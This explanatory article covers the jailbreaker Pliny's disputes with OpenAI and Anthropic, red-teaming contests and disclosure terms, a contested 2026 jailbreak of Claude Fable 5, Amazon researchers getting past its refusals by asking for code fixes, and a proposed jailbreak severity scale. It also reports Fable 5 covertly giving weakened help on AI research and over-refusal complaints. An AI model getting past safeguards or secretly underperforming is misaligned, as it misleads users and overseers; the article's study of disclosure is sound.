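Pliny's relations with OpenAI have been uneven too. The news site Decrypt reported that OpenAI banned Pliny's account and later let them back. No independent source has confirmed either step, and OpenAI has not explained them. A ban would fit the company's rules, since OpenAI says it may prohibit "attempts to circumvent our safeguards" and can revoke access.

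On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss and opened a $500,000 red-teaming contest for the smaller one on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). In a post dated August 6, Pliny announced a jailbreak and claimed that gpt-oss had produced material on an illegal drug, a firebomb, a nerve agent and malware. That date places the post between a few hours and about a day and a half after the launch. Dataconomy (2025) reproduces the post, which confirms that Pliny made the claim, but nobody seems to have checked the outputs independently.

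The claim is still easy to believe, because people can run gpt-oss with no outside classifier. It also weakens OpenAI's safety case less than it may seem to, because OpenAI was not counting on the guardrails to hold. Before the release, the company had retrained the models to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with them. It found that the retrained models still performed worse than o3, an existing OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level.

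The contest asked for new problems such as deception, sabotage and cheating on tasks, with reports that others could reproduce. Forbidden recipes weren't its main target either. Jailbreak research could still do well. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from a machine learning center in Munich, reports that Shuo Chen's team made the top 20 of more than 600 with a study of systematic weaknesses in the model's guardrails.

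OpenAI's contest came close to what Pliny had wanted from Anthropic on data. Entrants had to upload their findings as datasets, according to *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, a summary of the rules. One entrant, Team Unit420 (2025), put its work in the public domain and cited the contest's guidelines as the reason. Weedon (2025) argued in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that OpenAI should also explain which findings it acts on and why, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a contest leads to real changes.

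OpenAI set very different terms for GPT-5, which people can use only through its service. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions about biological and chemical safety. Only vetted applicants could take part, and a non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Applications opened the day before the gpt-oss contest closed. The difference makes some sense, because a published attack on GPT-5 could help people get around the safeguards of a stronger model, whereas people can already retrain gpt-oss and would gain little from a published attack on it.

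### The terms each side wants

Pay is the smallest part of the dispute. The laboratories offer large prizes, but mostly to whoever succeeds first. Pliny told Latent Space that they aren't trying to get rich from this work and would happily accept donations or grants.

The disagreement over secrecy is much harder to settle. John V said that some companies lose interest in hiring his and Pliny's group, BT6, once it asks to publish the data. He summarized the group's policy as "open source up until we can't be", which leaves some room for compromise. Other organizers have accepted Pliny's condition. HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition, for example, ran a Pliny track and released its dataset.

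Pliny doesn't claim to own the attacks and mainly wants everyone to have them, including companies that give nothing back. John V said several AI security startups scrape the BASI Discord server to build their products. The laboratories want broad rights to use what testers send them, without a duty to share it. Under Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026, which covers its software but not jailbreaks, reporters grant the company "full rights to use the vulnerability report data" to fix the problem, including by sharing it with third parties.

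Pliny has said much less in public about legal protection, but it may matter more to lesser-known testers. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), updated four days after the challenge closed, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. The policy excludes red teaming of Anthropic's models, although the company welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks. It is therefore unclear whether an uninvited jailbreaker has any protection.

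Anyone seeking that protection must also, in effect, report without conditions, because the policy rules out threats and demands for payment. It also asks researchers to wait for written notice before publishing. A tester who withheld a working jailbreak until Anthropic agreed to open its data would probably not be protected. Pliny avoided that problem by not competing. Testers can run an open-weight model such as gpt-oss on their own computers, so they have no account to lose.

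## Was Claude Fable 5 jailbroken in June 2026?

Pliny probably got Claude Fable 5 to give some answers that Anthropic had trained it to refuse. No public evidence shows that Pliny got past the safety classifiers guarding the model's most dangerous abilities, or that the answers would have helped anyone cause harm. Separately, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that the classifiers normally blocked, though weaker models could do the same work. Amazon's report led the US government to restrict Fable 5, but some coverage blamed Pliny.

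### The launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use because of its hacking skill. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. Its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice.

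Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside red-teaming organizations hadn't found one either, at least for long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, and a specialist team with more time might have found one. Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it wanted to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

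### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's denial

Pliny declared Fable 5 "LIBERATED" in a post on X, dated June 10 in a copy that the cybersecurity site HEAL Security republished. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said they had used several AI agents together to get useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published screenshots and what they said was Fable 5's system prompt.

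An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, already public information that gave no meaningful uplift. In its view, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and doesn't switch off the classifiers. Anthropic also said that a wider review of the model's recent use had found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce dangerous content.

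Another model plausibly wrote some of the outputs. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, so a conversation started with Fable 5 may include answers from Opus 4.8. The chemistry answers are the most likely to have come from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic sent it most biology and chemistry requests at launch. Anthropic can check, because it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, but outsiders can't see those records, and SecurityWeek doesn't report which outputs Anthropic meant. Full transcripts showing which model wrote each answer would be better evidence than screenshots.

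Some of Pliny's topics may not have involved the classifiers. Psychological manipulation isn't among the areas Anthropic listed for the classifiers at launch, so an answer about it may only have had to get past safety training. In its reply, Anthropic accepted that a determined user can talk the model out of a refusal, and it didn't claim that the safety training had held.

An automated test also makes Pliny's more modest success easy to believe. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used one AI model to attack others with thousands of harmful requests. Under the two kinds of attack used on every target, Fable 5 gave a harmful answer in 2.7 percent of 15,652 attempts, compared with 5.8 percent for Opus 4.8. An answer counted only if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful. The judges didn't measure uplift, so these figures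 don't contradict Anthropic's claim that Pliny's outputs gave none.

### Complaints about over-refusal

Pliny also complained in the post, describing a consensus that Fable 5 was "one of the most disappointing model drops of all time" and objecting that the release kept legitimate researchers from contributing. Many people with no interest in jailbreaking Fable 5 also found it too restrictive. Cybersecurity professionals later wrote in an open letter that people in their field had joked about its protections on launch day.

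Anthropic wrote at launch that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and would catch some harmless requests, but that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average doesn't show how often they triggered for the people most affected. Most of a biologist's questions might go to Opus 4.8, while someone using Fable 5 to plan a holiday would probably never notice the classifiers.

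Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 could also give deliberately weakened help with some AI research without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't. In a changelog to its *System Card* (2026) two days after launch, Anthropic was already referring to what it had first described as the "initial version" of these safeguards. Hidden weakening is arguably worse than over-refusal, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows to try another tool.

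### The Amazon report

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, describes what Amazon's researchers did in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had asked her to read the report. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked it to review the code for security issues. It refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and it wrote patches. In several manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts that tested the patches.

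According to Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026), the report reached the White House partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On the evening of June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the order was based on a single narrow jailbreak and called the situation a misunderstanding.

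Pliny's post had appeared two days earlier, and some accounts merged the two events. 0DIN, a group that tests models for jailbreaks, called the viral post the "proximate cause" of the shutdown. This is probably wrong, since Anthropic, Kahn and Moussouris all trace the order to Amazon's report. The post may have made officials more nervous, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Moussouris thinks Amazon hadn't found a guardrail bypass. Defenders need a model that can fix flaws, explain why the fixes matter and write tests to confirm that they work. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defense. Willison (2026), linking to her post, agreed that the ban was absurd. About 100 security professionals signed the open letter asking the government to lift the controls. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the signatures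 are weak evidence about what Amazon found, though they do give good reason to think that security workers rely on this ability.

Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. The request could still have been defensive, as Moussouris says, even if the output could help an attacker. How much that help matters depends on what the attacker could already get elsewhere.

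Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests in which several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results show that an attacker would have gained little from Amazon's examples, but not how much the technique could have unblocked. The examples used known or planted flaws, so they couldn't show whether the same request would get Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can. Anthropic says this is the ability it wants to block. A convincing test would repeat the request on code with much harder flaws, and neither Anthropic nor Amazon seems to have published one.

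Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the specific technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, so the change probably adds little protection against the attack that prompted it.

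The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Moussouris had predicted that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the particular technique, but the extra false alarms support her second claim. In July Moussouris was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails".

### Did Anthropic change what "jailbreak" means?

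Anthropic first said that Pliny's post showed no jailbreak of its safety systems. On June 30 it wrote that the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far were minor. The second statement doesn't name Pliny, so Anthropic may have been admitting that his post showed a minor jailbreak, or it may have meant only Amazon's technique and other reports.

Anthropic's use of the word did change, though. In its launch post, Anthropic used "jailbreaking" for attempts to bypass its safeguards. A few days later, by SecurityWeek's paraphrase, its spokesperson said that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and also give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack. By June 30 Anthropic was again using "jailbreak" for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and treating the amount of harm as a measure of severity. Amazon's technique counts as a minor jailbreak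 under this broader definition, but not as a jailbreak under the spokesperson's.

The broader definition is more useful. If a jailbreak must cause serious harm to count, a company can say nobody has jailbroken its model even when people regularly get past its safeguards. The spokesperson set aside Pliny's success against the model's refusals, but Anthropic lists training a model to decline dangerous requests among its defenses. Getting past that training is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense if Fable 5 wrote at least one answer it was supposed to refuse.

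The factual claims behind the two statements are still compatible. Anthropic said on June 30 that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests within this margin, but not to the dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore held the same position throughout, that people had got some unwanted answers out of Fable 5 but nothing that gave them a dangerous new ability.

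The system prompt that Pliny published doesn't affect this question. Anthropic wrote on July 2 that it doesn't try to stop people from extracting system prompts, and that it publishes them itself.

### Scoring the two cases

Anthropic's June 30 post also proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which is close to what this field calls uplift. Breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

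A fuller draft, which seems to be the latest public version, followed on July 2. It combines the scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one before. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores to get a minimum level, which they can raise but not lower. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws.

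The draft covers only cybersecurity, so most of the subjects in Pliny's post fall outside it. Applying it to the cybersecurity part of Pliny's claim and to Amazon's report gives roughly this:

| Criterion | Pliny's claim | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, according to Anthropic; outsiders can't check | None in the examples; unknown for harder flaws |
| Breadth | Unknown | Some: it worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task |
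| Ease of weaponization | Unknown, though using several agents suggests some effort | Mixed: an easy request, followed by manual work |
| Discoverability | High if others can repeat it from what Pliny published | High: the request is ordinary and the press has printed it |
| Likely level | CJS-0 if Anthropic is right | CJS-0 on the evidence so far |

Both cases depend almost entirely on capability gain. Amazon's technique is so easy to find that it would score high on discoverability, but that score counts only if the technique gives an attacker something new. If it allowed even slightly better flaw-finding than other models offer, the remaining scores would matter.

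Pliny's claim is even more uncertain. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks. A universal jailbreak of the kind Pliny tries to write could fit that description. An example of CJS-0 is a harmless demonstration of a common attack, taken from ordinary tutorials. Pliny's announcement could belong near either end of the scale, depending on what Fable 5 wrote and how reliably Pliny could get it to do so.

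Measuring capability gain against existing tools is sensible, but the comparison changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

The same rule can hide a shared problem when the existing tools are other AI models. Suppose five companies release models that can all help with the same attack. A jailbreak of any one model adds little to the help available from the other four, so each company can correctly call its own jailbreak minor. The attacker still gets help, but no single company's score reflects the problem across all five.

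### Who gets to grade a jailbreak?

Anthropic was a party to both disputes, wrote the draft scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and supplied most of the evidence for a score of zero. Its test results for weaker models may well be right, and the open letter independently makes a similar point about those models' abilities. Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But outsiders have no comparable evidence about Pliny's outputs, and the only reported review of them is Anthropic's own.

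In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have a reason to understate jailbreaks, because admitting a serious one damages their reputation. They support the new scale but want an independent expert to hear appeals, and eventually an outside organization to grade the reports. Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for them. Their proposal would be particularly useful in a case like Pliny's, where a reviewer could compare the screenshots with Anthropic's records without publishing anything dangerous.

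The rule against lowering a score makes it somewhat harder for a company to play down a finding. It doesn't help much if the company also decides that capability gain is zero, because the scoring then stops.

Anthropic has changed its terms for reporting jailbreaks to be closer to what Pliny wanted. With the relaunch, it opened a program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. The program doesn't pay, but Pliny had objected more to secrecy than to low pay. Anthropic's program for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and similar weapons still requires a non-disclosure agreement.

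### Later models

Pliny doesn't appear to have publicly claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 or Fable 5.2, though posts on X are easy to miss. The lack of a claim wouldn't show that either model is harder to jailbreak, since Pliny may not have tried or may not have published the result.

In an independent test of Fable 5.1 using the same two kinds of attack, Franco got harmful answers in 8.2 percent of attempts, about three times the rate for Fable 5. Part of the increase may be due to the newer attacking model Franco used against Fable 5.1. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a jailbreak that fails on one version will fail on the next.
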